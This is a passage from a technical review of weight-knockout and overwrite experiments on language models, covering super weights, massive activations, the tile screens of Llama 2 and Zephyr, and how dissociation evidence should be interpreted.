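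Gemma 2 is a more plausible case of a model without super weights. *House of Cards* ranked weights by the activations they produce, which is closer to searching for spikes. Unlike the Llama models, Gemma 2 models lost almost no performance even with many of the top-ranked weights set to zero.

It is also not entirely clear how Subramanian and colleagues chose the OLMo weights. According to their methods section, they ranked these weights by size, but according to the results table, the appendix and the list of limitations, they took the coordinates from Yu and colleagues. The methods section also describes a test of six models instead of ten, so it may date from an earlier version of the experiment. If they did rank the OLMo weights by size, that method succeeded in two models and failed in five, and the contrast between the two methods is less sharp than it appears in the table. Two other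 details need clarifying. The replication zeroed only two of the four super weights on the original list for OLMo-7B, and that list has none for Llama 3 8B.

The replication also tested whether the spikes depend on the prompt. The same nine weights in OLMo-1B produced the largest spikes in all 1,000 Wikipedia passages, and the next most consistent weight did so in 63% of them. The original list has only two super weights for this model, so consistent spikes don't prove that a weight is critical.

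### Important weights can be bad ones to train

Subramanian and colleagues tested whether training only the most important weights could efficiently teach a model a new task. Using OLMo-1B and the school science questions, they trained between 100 and 8,192 top-ranked weights and kept all the others fixed. Accuracy fell from 60.65% to about 25%, no better than guessing. Including each weight's neighbours in the matrix did not help.

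Training 4,096 randomly chosen weights in the Down matrices raised accuracy to 64.18%, although the team ran this control with only one seed. LoRA adapters reached 66.88%. Training too few weights therefore doesn't explain the failure. Subramanian and colleagues suggest that a weight with a very large input also gets a very large gradient, so training changes it too much while the weights around it stay fixed.

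OLMo-1B has only two known super weights, so the trained sets consisted mostly of other large weights. All the runs also used the same learning rate, which may have been too high for weights with large inputs. Even so, the experiment shows that a ranking by importance can be a bad guide to which weights to train.

### Candidate rows in 22 models

Tzanakakis, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Structure is not mechanism*, asked whether the weights alone can predict how much damage a knockout will do. They tested 16 text models and six genomic models, which process DNA sequences. Some of the models predict the next token, while others fill in hidden tokens. Each knockout covered a whole row of Down, which contains all the weights that write to one residual coordinate in one layer.

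For most models, the team chose the candidate row by its activation ratio, which is the row's largest output on a sample text divided by the median of these largest outputs across all rows in the layer. A candidate needed a ratio of at least 5. Six candidates came from earlier work, including three rows that contain published super weights. The team chose all the candidates before measuring any damage, then halved each candidate row in one test and zeroed it in another.

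Each candidate had two sets of controls from its own layer. One contained five random rows. The other contained the five rows with the largest norm, where the norm measures how strongly a row can respond to the MLP's input. If d(k, i) is an entry of Down and g(i) and u(i) are the matching rows of Gate and Up, the norm of row k is that of the matrix

U(k) = Σ over i of d(k, i) · g(i) u(i)ᵀ

The team also measured concentration, the share of the matrix's squared norm that lies in its strongest direction. Neither measure requires running the model.

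Zeroing the candidate did more damage than the median random control in 20 of 22 models, and more than the median top-norm control in 19. The search is therefore good at finding rows that matter more than their neighbours, but the effects ranged from a 0.79% decrease in loss to a 698.87% increase. The median margin over the random controls was only 0.88 percentage points, so the difference was tiny in about half of the models.

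Neither structural measure reliably predicted the size of the effect. The rank correlation between concentration and damage was 0.07. For the norm, it was 0.44 across all 22 models but −0.04 among the ten text models that predict the next token. These samples are too small to exclude a moderate relationship. However, the top-norm controls typically raised the loss by only 0.11%, so a large norm is not enough to make a row critical.

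### A second critical row

Comparing one row per model could hide a relationship within a layer. Tzanakakis and colleagues therefore zeroed 36 rows, one at a time, in one layer of SmolLM2-1.7B, a text model, and did the same in GENERator, a genomic model. Among rows with an activation ratio below 5, the ratio did not predict damage. Above 5, zeroing rows with higher ratios usually did more damage, with rank correlations of 0.98 in SmolLM2 and 0.64 in GENERator.

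A rank correlation of 0.98 did not prevent a large error. In SmolLM2, row 227 had the highest ratio, 3,182, and zeroing it raised the loss by 698.9%. Row 749 came second with a ratio of 359, but zeroing it raised the loss by only 2.2%. Row 161 came fourth with a ratio of 64, yet zeroing it raised the loss by 287.2%, so a search that kept only the top candidate would have missed a second critical row.

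The search can also return the wrong layer. In OLMo-7B, row 269 in layer 2 has the highest ratio, but zeroing it raised the loss by only 2.4%. Zeroing the same row in layer 1, which contains a published super weight, raised the loss by 111.8%.

The three rows in SmolLM2 also interact:

| Rows zeroed | Sum of separate effects on loss | Joint effect |
|---|---|---|
| 227 and 161 | +986.1% | +866.6% |
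| 227 and 749 | +701.1% | +772.9% |
| 161 and 749 | +289.4% | +2.1% |

Removing row 749 almost completely prevents the damage from removing row 161. Failing to restore the weights properly could produce a similar result, so the team repeated all the tests with separate code, checked the intact model after every restoration, and got identical results. The weights of the two rows point in unusually similar directions, although the effect might suggest that the rows normally oppose each other. The cause is still unknown.

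In DNABERT-2, another genomic model, zeroing two rows one at a time raised the loss by only 0.02 and 0.006, but zeroing both raised it by 2.04, as expected if the rows back each other up.

### A rescue at the first token

In GENERator, the team tested whether the effect of a critical row comes from a particular position in the sequence. They removed or restored the output of row 2371 in layer 4 at chosen tokens:

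| Contribution of row 2371 | Loss |
|---|---|
| Intact | 6.385 |
| Removed at every token | 8.754 |
| Removed only at the first token | 8.722 |
| Removed everywhere except the first token | 6.386 |
| Removed at every token, then restored at the first | 6.386 |
| Removed at every token, then restored at another position | 8.754 |

Restoring the row's contribution at the first token undid 99.96% of the damage, while restoring it at another position undid none. Removing the contribution only at the first token caused nearly all the damage. The model therefore depends on this row almost entirely through that token. The rescue in Llama 7B was far less complete, but that test used a different model and restored a single activation, so the results don't contradict each other.

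The GENERator experiments also include the kind of comparison needed to interpret the shift towards common words in Llama 7B. After the team zeroed row 2371, the share of the letters G and C in the DNA that the model generated fell from 42.0% to 30.7%. The share fell in much the same way when they replaced the row with a random vector, scaled to do about as much damage as zeroing. The change in composition therefore seems to be a symptom of the damage and not to depend on the row's learned values. The team tried only one random direction, but the result makes it more likely that a preference for common words is also a general symptom of damage.

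### Tracing the path

A rescue experiment can identify an intermediate step, but explaining the mechanism also requires showing where the signal comes from and what later layers do with it. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traced massive activations through Llama 2 7B and several other models.

The path begins in the attention blocks, where the first token can attend only to itself, so each block applies the same linear transformation to it in every prompt. In the early layers, this transformation moves the token's vector towards a particular direction s. Almost any token can trigger the process. In Llama 2, 31,887 of the 32,000 tokens in the vocabulary produce massive activations when they come first.

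An early MLP then amplifies the vector. For a residual coordinate k that carries massive activations, its output is approximately

y(k) ≈ λ · (s · h)²

where h is the normalised input and λ is a large constant determined by the weights. Doubling the input's component along s quadruples the output. The constant is large partly because of a few extreme entries in Down, as Yu and colleagues found. The residual stream carries the resulting value through the middle layers until a late block adds a similar value with the opposite sign.

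The massive values account for nearly all of the vector's length, so tokens with massive activations have almost identical vectors after normalisation. Their keys are then nearly constant too, which lets many heads use these tokens as attention sinks.

Mao and colleagues dispute part of this account. The formula depends on SiLU passing its inputs through almost unchanged, which was approximately true in only one of the six models they examined. They attribute the amplification to a single input coordinate. In Llama 3.2 1B this is coordinate 894, which had a value of 8.8 on a first token while all the others were below 2 in size. When they fed the MLP random inputs, moving the largest value to coordinate 894 produced massive activations, but moving it to either of two other coordinates did not. In both accounts, the output grows with the square of the input signal.

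The link from super weights to attention sinks is less certain. Yu and colleagues found that sinks persisted after they removed super weights, whereas Wesel found that removing them from Qwen3 reduced attention to the first token. *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (2026) concludes that the causal link between massive activations and sinks depends on the architecture. Sinks may have persisted in Llama 7B simply because the knockout left a quarter of the massive activation in place, and a quarter of such a large value can still dominate the normalised vector. However, this explanation makes the model's collapse harder to account for. Apple, where Yu and colleagues did the work, still lists the precise mechanism of super weights as an open question.

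Massive activations are not essential for predicting text. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained a seven-billion-weight model with an extra normalisation step at the end of each block. Its largest activation was 520, compared with 3,818 in the standard version, but its perplexity was slightly better (9.8 against 10.1) and its attention sinks were almost as common. A model that collapses without its massive activations has come to depend on them during training.

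### The order of follow-up tests

The most economical order starts with cheap tests that can rule out a hit and leaves the detailed work until last:

1. **Replicate the hit.** Test it on new prompts, after restoring the weights from a clean copy. If the work continues a published result, use the published coordinates first and a new selection method separately, so that a failure has only one possible cause.
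2. **Vary the strength.** Halve the unit as well as zeroing it, and try a modest amplification.
3. **Compare controls.** Alongside random and matched controls, use units with equally large inputs if possible. Test other high-ranking units in the same layer too, both alone and together with the hit.
4. **Attempt a rescue.** Restore the suspected consequence while the unit stays knocked out, and make an equal restoration somewhere else as a control. Report the share recovered on more than one readout, since accuracy and loss can give very different figures.
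5. **Trace the path.** Look upstream for what activates the unit and downstream for what uses its output, and change each proposed step separately.

Controls come before the rescue because a successful rescue doesn't show that a unit is special. If zeroing any row in a layer did equal damage, restoring the lost output might reverse it every time. The rescue comes before tracing because it narrows the search, which in GENERator went from a row's effect on the whole sequence to its effect on one token.

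## An exhaustive screen of two models, read closely

Hu and colleagues altered every tile in the attention and MLP matrices of two models. Their screen produced hundreds of thousands of hits, but they followed up few of them, whereas several teams have followed up super weights, each of which is a single hit. Their paper, which appeared in August 2024 and was last revised in January 2026, describes the patterns in detail but leaves most of their causes open. The explanations and calculations below are this report's own unless a source is named, and they come with tests that could refute them.

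### The seven experiments

The models were Llama 2 7B and Zephyr, a chat model trained from Mistral 7B. The team set each tile to zero, to its matrix's maximum value and to its matrix's minimum value, and counted any difference from the unaltered model's output as a hit. They ran some experiments on only one of the models.

| Experiment | Prompt | Seed | Token limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python0 | A bubble sort program in Python | 0 | 150 |
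| Python10 | The same | 10 | 150 |
| Java | A bubble sort program in Java | 0 | 150 |
| Drosophila | The life cycle of the fruit fly | 0 | 150 |
| Newton | Isaac Newton's achievements and influence | 0 | 300 |
| P53 | Ten pathways that link the p53 gene to cancer | 0 | 300 |
| Mmlu21 | 21 multiple-choice questions on international law | 0 | – |

All the experiments except the multiple-choice one sampled tokens at a temperature of 0.7, which favours likely tokens more than the raw probabilities do. The law questions included 14 that the unaltered model answers correctly and seven that it gets wrong.

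For further study, Hu and colleagues selected hits from the fruit-fly prompt, taking at most three for each distinct text. This left 127,350 hits for Llama 2 and 136,522 for Zephyr, so the prompt must have produced at least 42,000 different texts from each model. Most hits had only a slight effect, such as changing one answer out of 21.

### Why zeros rarely changed the text

Overwriting parameters with extreme values produced many more hits than zeroing them, probably in large part because overwrites are stronger perturbations, as described earlier. But the gap was several orders of magnitude in most cases, and if hits rose in proportion to strength, a perturbation fifty times stronger would produce only about fifty times as many.

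The fixed seed may explain the rest. If tokens are laid along a line, as in the earlier picture, the random draws land in the same places in every test, so a perturbation changes the text only if it pushes a boundary between two tokens past one of the draws. With about 140 draws, the closest one is typically a few tenths of a percentage point from a boundary. A knockout that moves the boundaries by a hundredth of a percentage point never reaches that draw, while an overwrite fifty times stronger often does. Hits would then begin abruptly at a certain strength.

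This would also explain why tiles in different parts of a matrix often gave identical texts, since they may all have changed the outcome of the same draw. An experimenter could check this by recording how far each draw lies from a boundary in the unaltered model. The mildest hits should change the token whose draw lies closest to a boundary.

The paper reports no repeated runs of the unaltered models, so it has no noise floor. But knocking out parameters by setting them to zero produced few hits, and random variation between runs would have affected those tests too. If it had changed 4% of texts, about 4% of knockouts would have looked like hits. Noise can therefore explain only a tiny share of the hits from extreme values, provided that the team ran both kinds of test on the same hardware and with the same batch sizes.

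### The sensitive columns

In the V matrices, hits recurred in tile columns 22 and 39 of Llama 2 and column 32 of Zephyr, with both the maximum and the minimum and on many prompts. In most V matrices, column 39 in Llama 2 and column 32 in Zephyr also contained the tiles that lowered the law score the most.

Sun, Chen and colleagues found massive activations in these same columns, at coordinates 1,415 and 2,533 in Llama 2 and 2,070 in Mistral 7B. Yu and colleagues found Mistral 7B's super weight in the row that writes to coordinate 2,070. Neither team examined Zephyr, but both found that instruction tuning left the positions unchanged in another version of Mistral 7B. If the three columns had been chosen at random, the chance of matching all three would be about one in 129,000.

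The match depends on numbering the tiles from zero, as Hu and colleagues do when they divide a tile's starting coordinate by 64. If the count started at one, none of the three columns would match. Column 23 appears in one figure legend for layer 1, which may be a slip for 22 or a different column. The match also requires the numbers to refer to inputs rather than outputs. In Zephyr they must, because Mistral 7B's V matrices have only 1,024 rows, or 16 rows of tiles, so there is no tile row 32.

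The likely route from an overwritten tile to a changed text runs through the first token:

1. The massive activations make up nearly all of the first token's vector. In Llama 2 they average 2,557 and −1,507. Normalisation shrinks them to about 55 and −32, before the trained normalisation weights apply, and shrinks a typical coordinate from 0.2 to about 0.004.
2. Overwriting a V tile with a constant c adds c times the sum of the tile's 64 inputs to 64 outputs. On the first token, that sum is about 55 or −32 in the two sensitive columns and about 0.03 in a typical one.
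3. Later tokens direct much of their attention to the first token, so they all receive the altered value. As Sun, Chen and colleagues found, the contribution from tokens with massive activations is normally almost the same at every later position, like a constant. The overwrite replaces it with a wrong constant throughout the text.

A large error in either direction does damage, so both extremes produce hits. This mechanism doesn't depend on the subject of the prompt, which fits the recurrence across experiments.

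This explanation also makes different predictions for the other attention matrices. In Q, the massive activation affects the first token's query, but the first token can attend only to itself, so changing its query makes no difference. Columns 22 and 39 should therefore be much less sensitive in Q than in V, though overwriting them should still have some effect, because the first full stop or line break in Llama 2 also carries massive activations. In K, an overwrite changes how much attention the first token attracts, so the same columns should be sensitive. Within V, the most damaging tiles should belong to the heads that attend most to the first token. The hit maps for Q and K are enough to test the first two predictions without running the model again.

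The route does not cover the earliest layers. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that Llama 2's massive activations arise in the MLP of layer 1, counting from zero, and disappear in the MLP of layer 30. Attention comes before the MLP in each layer, so only the V matrices in layers 2 to 30 receive these activations. Yet Hu and colleagues show that column 39 stands out in layer 0 as well as in layers 2 to 5, and the column labelled 23 is in layer 1.

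Part of the explanation may be that early attention steers the first token towards the direction that triggers massive activations. Overwriting V in layer 0 or 1 could prevent this, but that doesn't explain why the same columns matter. The outputs that Hu and colleagues print begin with a start-of-text marker, which suggests the first token was identical in every prompt. If the marker's vector is large in column 39, that column would stand out in layer 0 too. Checking the marker's row of the embedding table and the first layer's normalisation weights would show whether this is the case.

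A rescue experiment would test the whole route by overwriting a tile in column 39 while keeping the original weights for the first token and any other token with massive activations. In layers 2 to 30, this should restore the behaviour, but keeping the original weights for an ordinary token instead should not.

### The most damaging tiles

Hu and colleagues also looked for overwrites that badly damaged both kinds of task, which they defined as a word-overlap similarity below 0.5 on the fruit-fly text and at most 8 correct answers out of 21, where random guessing would give about 5. In Llama 2, 421 of about 3.2 million overwrites met both criteria, and they fell in 21 matrices. In Zephyr, 922 of about 3.4 million did, and they fell in 14. Over 90% of these overwrites lay along columns in no more than four matrices per model.

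The 421 hits represent far fewer than 421 separate discoveries. One column of V in Llama 2 contains 64 tiles, and therefore 128 overwrites, so three full columns could account for nine-tenths of the hits. If one extreme input causes every tile in a column to fail, the whole column counts as one finding.

In Zephyr's layer 28 Gate matrix, the harmful tiles form two rows instead of columns. This difference may come from the plotting, because the figures show all Gate and Up matrices transposed. If the text describes the figures, these rows are columns of the stored matrix, and each takes input from 64 residual coordinates. One of the two should then be column number 32. Each column crosses 224 tiles, so the two together contain 896 overwrites, enough to account for most of the 922. The pattern would then match the other results, though this wouldn't explain why layer 28 stands out from its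 neighbours.

Every hit in that matrix made Zephyr reply with something other than A, B, C or D on at least some of the 21 law questions, and 34% of the hits did so on all of them. When the model still gave a letter, it was the same letter as before, even on questions it had originally got wrong. Hu and colleagues conclude that the model kept the knowledge but had trouble expressing it. That is plausible, but the questions that still received a letter may be the ones on which the model was most confident.

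### Complementary patterns

In many matrices, the hits from the maximum and the minimum form complementary patterns. When a tile in one column responds to the maximum, the tile in the same row of a paired column tends to respond to the minimum. The same holds for pairs of rows. Hu and colleagues found this in both models and in every type of matrix, most clearly in the middle and later layers.

The formula for an overwrite predicts such a pattern. Let S(C) be the sum of the inputs to tile column C. Let G(R) be the sum of the slopes of the readout with respect to the 64 outputs in tile row R. If one token dominates and the old weights are small compared with the new value c, then to first order

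effect = c · S(C) · G(R)

The sign of the effect is therefore the product of a row's sign, a column's sign and the sign of c. With a fixed seed, the nearest boundary has to move in one particular direction to pass the draw. Suppose that positive effects do this, that the maximum is 1 and that the minimum is −1. An invented example with two rows and two columns gives:

| | Column with S = 3 | Column with S = −2 |
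|---|---|---|
| Row with G = 2 | S · G = 6, hit from the maximum | S · G = −4, hit from the minimum |
| Row with G = −1 | S · G = −3, hit from the minimum | S · G = 2, hit from the maximum |

The columns are complementary, and so are the rows. Where the approximation holds, any matrix, even one with random weights, would show this pattern, so it isn't evidence that training arranged the weights in complementary groups.

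The same account can explain why the complementary pattern is noticeably stronger in Python10 than in Python0, although the two differ only in their seed. The pattern is clean if one draw lies much closer to a boundary than the others, because nearly all hits then depend on the same S and G. When several draws are about equally close, their patterns overlap and blur.

The Gate matrix behaves differently. Its pattern was lopsided after Hu and colleagues rearranged its rows or columns, and they suggest that SiLU might be the cause. The overwrite formula supports this explanation, since a Gate overwrite holds 64 neurons open when c · S is strongly positive but acts much like a knockout when it is strongly negative. Similarly, Mao and colleagues prove that as one positive input to an MLP grows, each neuron's contribution either grows with the square of that input or becomes negligible by comparison,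 depending on the sign of the neuron's gate weight.

Most hits in Gate should therefore come from whichever extreme makes c · S positive. Which extreme does so depends only on the input column, so the maximum and minimum hits should separate by residual coordinate, not by neuron. The published description isn't enough to confirm this, because the maps are transposed and the text and legend are inconsistent about which panel shows which rearrangement.

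Testing the explanation for an attention matrix in Llama 2 takes one forward pass to measure all 64 values of S and one backward pass for the 64 values of G. These 128 numbers predict which extreme will affect each of the 4,096 tiles. Guessing would be right about half the time on tiles with a single kind of hit, so accuracy near 50% would refute the explanation. The rearranged maps also need a control, because Hu and colleagues sorted rows or columns by their correlation with the best reference line they could find, which makes even random data look more orderly. Sorting shuffled maps the same way would show how much order the procedure creates.

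### Matrices that favour one extreme

Some matrices responded mainly to the maximum and others mainly to the minimum. The paper measures this with

bias = |hits from maximum − hits from minimum| / larger number of one-sided hits

where a one-sided hit is a tile that responds to only one of the extremes. Above a threshold of 20%, 14% of Llama 2's matrices favoured the maximum and 19% the minimum. In Zephyr, the figures were 14% and 11%. The threshold is low enough that 56 one-sided hits against 44 would pass it, though the method also requires a certain number of hits relative to the size of the matrix.

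The direction of the bias hardly depended on the prompt and followed no pattern across layers. In Llama 2, the Down matrices of layers 24 and 26 favoured the maximum, while that of layer 25 favoured the minimum. Hu and colleagues consider the bias an intrinsic property of the models, but it may be only a property of two weights in each matrix, because the maximum and the minimum can differ in size and are the same for every prompt.

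Listing the extremes of all 224 matrices would take minutes, because it requires only the weights. The explanation is wrong if the larger extreme doesn't match the direction of the bias in most of the biased matrices. A rerun with positive and negative constants of equal size would be more conclusive, since any bias that remained could not come from unequal strength.

### Comparisons between layers, tasks and models

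Unequal constants also undermine comparisons between layers. In Llama 2, the number of MLP hits varies with depth and is low at layer 0 and layers 20 to 25, while the number of distinct texts is much higher in layers 30 and 31. Both counts vary less across layers in Zephyr. Hu and colleagues suggest that Llama 2 underuses many weights and relies too heavily on its last two layers, which might help explain why it performs worse than Zephyr.

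An and colleagues, however, found some of Llama 2's most extreme weights in the Down matrices of those same two layers. A larger constant does more damage, and strong damage produces more varied texts than changing the outcome of a single draw. The concentration may therefore reflect the screen's constants. A silent tile may still be used. Almost all knockouts were silent, so if silence meant that a tile was unused, nearly the whole model would be unused.

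Some of Zephyr's matrices, including two-thirds of those after layer 16, produced no hits on the law questions. This is harder to attribute to the constants, because the same overwrites did change Zephyr's other outputs. Llama 2 produced about as many hits on the questions as on the descriptive prompts. Hu and colleagues do not explain the difference between the models. One possibility is that Zephyr has a wider gap between its two highest-scoring options, since an answer changes only when a perturbation closes that gap. Measuring the gaps in the unaltered models would test this. If Zephyr's are not wider, its later layers may matter less for these questions.

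The comparison between prompts needs a correction for chance. Hu and colleagues score the overlap between two maps as the share of tiles with the same result, with half credit for a tile where one map has hits from both extremes and the other from only one. Tiles with no hits in either map count as full agreement. If coding prompts affected 2% of tiles and descriptive prompts 6%, and the hits fell at random, these tiles alone would give an overlap of 96% between two coding maps, 92% between a coding and a descriptive map, and 88% between two descriptive maps.

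Coding prompts generally produced fewer hits, so part of their greater similarity may be an artefact. But the lower number of hits doesn't readily explain why the two Python maps were more alike than the Python and Java maps. Counting only tiles with a hit in at least one map would give a fairer comparison.

### Overwrites that made Zephyr write verse

The most striking hits changed the kind of text that Zephyr wrote. When asked about the life cycle of the fruit fly, the unaltered model listed the stages. After one overwrite, it wrote a poem that began "staring through a microscope", and after another, it wrote a comic dialogue in which a character called otta considers becoming a fly. Hu and colleagues call hits of this kind "writer" mutations.

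To see whether the effect was general, the team tested the selected hits on 151 short prompts, 101 literary and 50 factual, producing about 40 million outputs across the two models. They then recorded each altered model's most frequent opening word. The unaltered Zephyr most often began with "The", in 76 of its 151 outputs. With one of the overwrites, 101 outputs began with "staring".

The most frequent opening word was a rare one like this one for 2,192 of the Zephyr hits (1.6%) and 1,636 of the Llama 2 hits (1.3%). These hits were concentrated in a few matrices, mostly Down, and especially in layers 1 and 30. Hits with the same opening word shared one or a few tile rows, even in different matrices and layers, while hits with different opening words often shared tile columns.

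This arrangement is what a fixed pattern added to the output would produce. A tile row in Down or O writes to 64 residual coordinates, which are the same in every layer. An overwrite adds c · S to all of them. If U(w, i) is the unembedding's weight for word w at coordinate i, and the final normalisation is left aside, the word's score changes by

c · S(C) · Σ over i in R of U(w, i)

The row R determines which words gain, and the column C determines only the strength and direction of the push. The same row should therefore favour the same word in different layers, and a column with large inputs should favour different words in different rows. Reversing the sign of c · S would favour a different word, so each row could have two words, one for each sign.

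An experimenter can test this using only the weights. For each tile row, they sum the unembedding over the row's 64 coordinates, with the final normalisation weights applied, and find the word with the largest positive or negative sum. "Staring", "otta" and "betrayal", three of the rare openings, should rank at or near the top for their own rows. If they don't, the layers in between must transform the signal.

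Layers 1 and 30 are also where Llama 2's massive activations arise and disappear. Some inputs to Down are extremely large there on the first token, which makes S large too. But a false signal on the first token can reach the opening word only through attention, and each layer's V and O matrices would transform it differently, so it is unclear why the same row should favour the same word in layers 1, 14 and 30, as it did in Zephyr. Applying the overwrite only to the first token, and then only to the last token of the prompt, would show which route matters.

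The overwritten weights may have nothing to do with poetry. A description prompt followed by a lower-case "staring" already looks like the start of a poem, and a name followed by a colon looks like a script. The missing control would add these words to the prompt and let the unaltered Zephyr continue. If it writes verse or dialogue about as often, the overwrite did little more than set the first word. If it writes prose instead, the overwrite must also influence what follows.

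The quality of the writing fits the idea that overwrites push the model's output with varying strength. The best poems and dialogues came from overwrites that left all 21 law answers unchanged, while overwrites that sharply lowered the law score made the text incoherent. A mild push could change the opening word, where many words are plausible, without overriding later words or the choice between A and B. Hu and colleagues judged that the better "writer" models excelled on the literary prompts and did worse on the factual ones, but they describe no blind rating in their methods. They also report similar performance on coding and on the full multiple-choice test, but don't show the data. The Llama 2 hits that produced rare opening words followed the same rules of position but did not change the form of the text.

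### Claims that survive the audit

The screen has no controls matched for size, but comparisons within one matrix are mostly fair. All maximum overwrites in a matrix use the same constant, so they change the weights by nearly the same amount, and each tile serves as a control for the others. The sensitive columns are therefore well established, as is the finding that hits with the same opening word share rows. The complementary patterns are probably real too, though they likely result from how overwriting works. Comparisons between matrices, layers or models lack these controls, so the claims about sign bias and underused layers remain unproven until someone repeats the tests at equal strength.

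The screen used a narrow set of prompts, which limits what it can show about particular abilities. Two of the six open-ended experiments used the same prompt, so the whole screen used only five open-ended prompts and 21 questions from one area of law. A column probably matters for most text if changing it disrupts the responses to all of these. When changing a tile disrupts only the law questions, the tile could be involved in law, in multiple-choice questions or merely in a close decision between two letters.

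The paper also doesn't report how similar two texts from the unaltered model are when only the seed differs, so a similarity score of 0.6 could be ordinary variation. The overwrites that also lowered the law score to 8 or below are more convincing, because that score didn't depend on wording.

The screen also includes a positive control that the paper doesn't discuss. Llama 2's super weight is in layer 1, at row 2,533 and column 7,890 of Down, which puts it in tile row 39 and tile column 123. Zephyr's should be in tile row 32 and tile column 114 of the same matrix, if it is where Yu and colleagues found it in Mistral 7B. Zeroing either tile removes that model's super weight, so these two knockouts should be among the few that ruin the text. If they are listed as silent in the supplementary data, either the screen missed a known critical weight or these models don't need it.

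## What a hit does and does not show about mechanism

A hit shows that changing a unit's weights changes the model's output. It takes more evidence to support the claim, common in papers, that the unit stores a fact or performs a task. The kind of evidence depends on whether the claim concerns necessity, sufficiency or specificity.

### Necessity, sufficiency and specificity

A unit is necessary for a behaviour if removing the unit's contribution, while leaving the rest of the model unchanged, makes the behaviour fail. It is sufficient if supplying its contribution makes the behaviour appear where it was absent. It is specific to the behaviour if that behaviour depends on the unit much more than equally demanding behaviours do.

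Suppose a model closes a bracket only when units A and B both work, so each unit is necessary but not sufficient. If either unit can close the bracket alone, each is sufficient but not necessary, and knocking out one has no effect, as happens with self-repair. Sufficiency also depends on what surrounds the unit, which is why the weights that Orgad and colleagues found for harmful answers are necessary but not sufficient.

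| Intervention | Necessity | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Knockout | Supported, if the zeros themselves did not cause the damage | Not tested |
| Overwrite | Not supported, because a false signal may have caused the failure | Supported for the new value only, not for the trained weights |
| Transplant from a trained model into its base | Not tested | Supported, given the rest of the base model |
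| Transplant from the base into the trained model | Supported for what the extra training changed | Not tested |

None of these interventions shows that an effect is specific to one behaviour unless the experimenter also measures other tasks. The second row applies to the overwrites that made Zephyr write verse.

A part can be sufficient for most of an effect without being necessary for most of it. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, trained LoRA adapters for 17 tasks in 18 language models. For an input z, an adapter ΔW adds ΔW · z to the output. With μ for the average input, this splits into

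ΔW · z = ΔW · μ + ΔW · (z − μ)

where the first part is the same for every prompt and the second varies. Keeping only the constant part preserved 85% of the adapter's improvement. Removing it still left 61%, and two other ways of removing it left 84% and 75%. A study that only removed the constant part would have credited it with between 16 and 39% of the improvement, while one that only kept it would have credited it with 85%. Both measurements are correct, because either part can do much of the work when the other is missing.

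### Single and double dissociations

Specificity claims usually rest on dissociations. In this invented example, the experimenter knocks out two units and tests two abilities:

| | Mathematics | Spelling |
|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 80% | 80% |
| Unit A knocked out | 30% | 78% |
| Unit B knocked out | 79% | 35% |

If knocking out unit A impairs one task but spares another, that is a single dissociation, and it could arise just because the impaired task is harder. If knocking out unit B has the opposite effect, the two results form a double dissociation, which rules out that explanation. Neuropsychologists have traditionally gone on to infer that the two abilities have separate modules.

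Two behaviours can rely on the same parts of a network even when damage to one part mainly impairs the first behaviour and damage to another part mainly impairs the second. Plaut (1995), in *Double Dissociation Without Modularity*, argued this using a network that learned to get from the spelling of words to their meanings. As McClelland and Lupyan describe it in *Double dissociations never license simple inferences about underlying brain organization*, the network processed concrete and abstract words with the same connections, some of which fed signals forward while others were recurrent, feeding signals back into the network. Concrete words had more features of meaning, so they made better use of the recurrent connections and depended less on the forward ones. As a result, damage to the forward connections mainly impaired abstract words, and damage to the recurrent ones mainly impaired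 concrete words.

McClelland and Lupyan produced a double dissociation in a network that learned the past tense of English verbs. They applied each impairment before training. One removed 80% of the connections, and the other kept the network from receiving the regular ending, as in "liked", 60% of the time.

| Network | Regular verbs correct | Irregular verbs correct |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 100% | 100% |
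| 80% of connections removed | 75% | 22% |
| Regular ending often inaudible | 38% | 97% |

The network had a single system for both regular and irregular verbs, although someone who saw only these scores might conclude that it had one system for rules and another for exceptions. Irregular verbs require sensitivity to particular combinations of sounds, which a sparsely connected network learns poorly. The second impairment hid the information that regular verbs need.

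Bullinaria, in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, considers Plaut's result less of a challenge than it seems, and thinks the disagreement is mostly about terms. Some researchers would call two sets of connections modules if they contribute differently to two kinds of word. In the networks Bullinaria studied, where every unit contributed to every item, damage produced only single dissociations once the networks were large enough and the items were matched for how often they occurred. In a weight screen, a double dissociation therefore shows that two tasks depend on two units to different degrees, but not that either unit is reserved for one task.

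Bullinaria also describes a weaker pattern that can come from one shared resource. Suppose mild damage lowers mathematics to 60% and spelling to 90%, and severe damage lowers them to 50% and 20%. The severely damaged model is worse at both tasks, but the result looks like a double dissociation because mathematics is lower than spelling after mild damage and higher after severe damage. In a stronger result, such as the invented one above, each knockout leaves the model better at one task than the other knockout does.

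Chance can also produce a double dissociation. *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* presents a network with a single mechanism whose apparent double dissociations were the two tails of a bell curve. A large screen produces many such extreme results. If each of Llama 2 7B's 1.58 million tiles had an independent 1% chance of registering as a hit on each of two tasks, about 15,700 tiles would seem specific to the first task and as many to the second. An experimenter could pick one from each list and report a perfect double dissociation. Retesting both tiles on new prompts would show that most such pairs were flukes.

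### Screening a chip whose design is known

Nobody knows the true mechanism behind a language model's behaviour, so it is hard to tell how misleading a screen can be. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, avoided this problem by applying the methods of neuroscience to the MOS 6502, an early home computer chip that engineers understand completely. They simulated all 3,510 of its main transistors as it started the video games *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*. They disturbed one transistor at a time and recorded whether each game still drew its first picture.

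| Games that failed to start | Transistors |
|---|---|
| All three | 1,560 |
| Two | 200 |
| One | 186 |
| None | 1,565 |

The counts add up to 3,511, one more than the stated number of transistors, but this doesn't affect the argument. About 5% of the transistors seemed to be specific to one game, so a researcher might have concluded that the chip has *Donkey Kong* transistors. Jonas and Kording call this finding "grossly misleading", because the transistors carry out simple operations, such as adding binary digits, and the chip contains nothing dedicated to any game.

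Suppose that a transistor helps carry out one instruction, and that of the three games only *Donkey Kong* uses this instruction before drawing its first picture. Disturbing the transistor then stops only *Donkey Kong*, so the transistor looks specific to that game. If the experimenter adds a fourth game that uses the instruction, the same transistor no longer looks specific to one game, so its label depends on which games are tested. In the same way, a tile that affects only law questions may perform an operation that the other prompts in the screen happened not to need.

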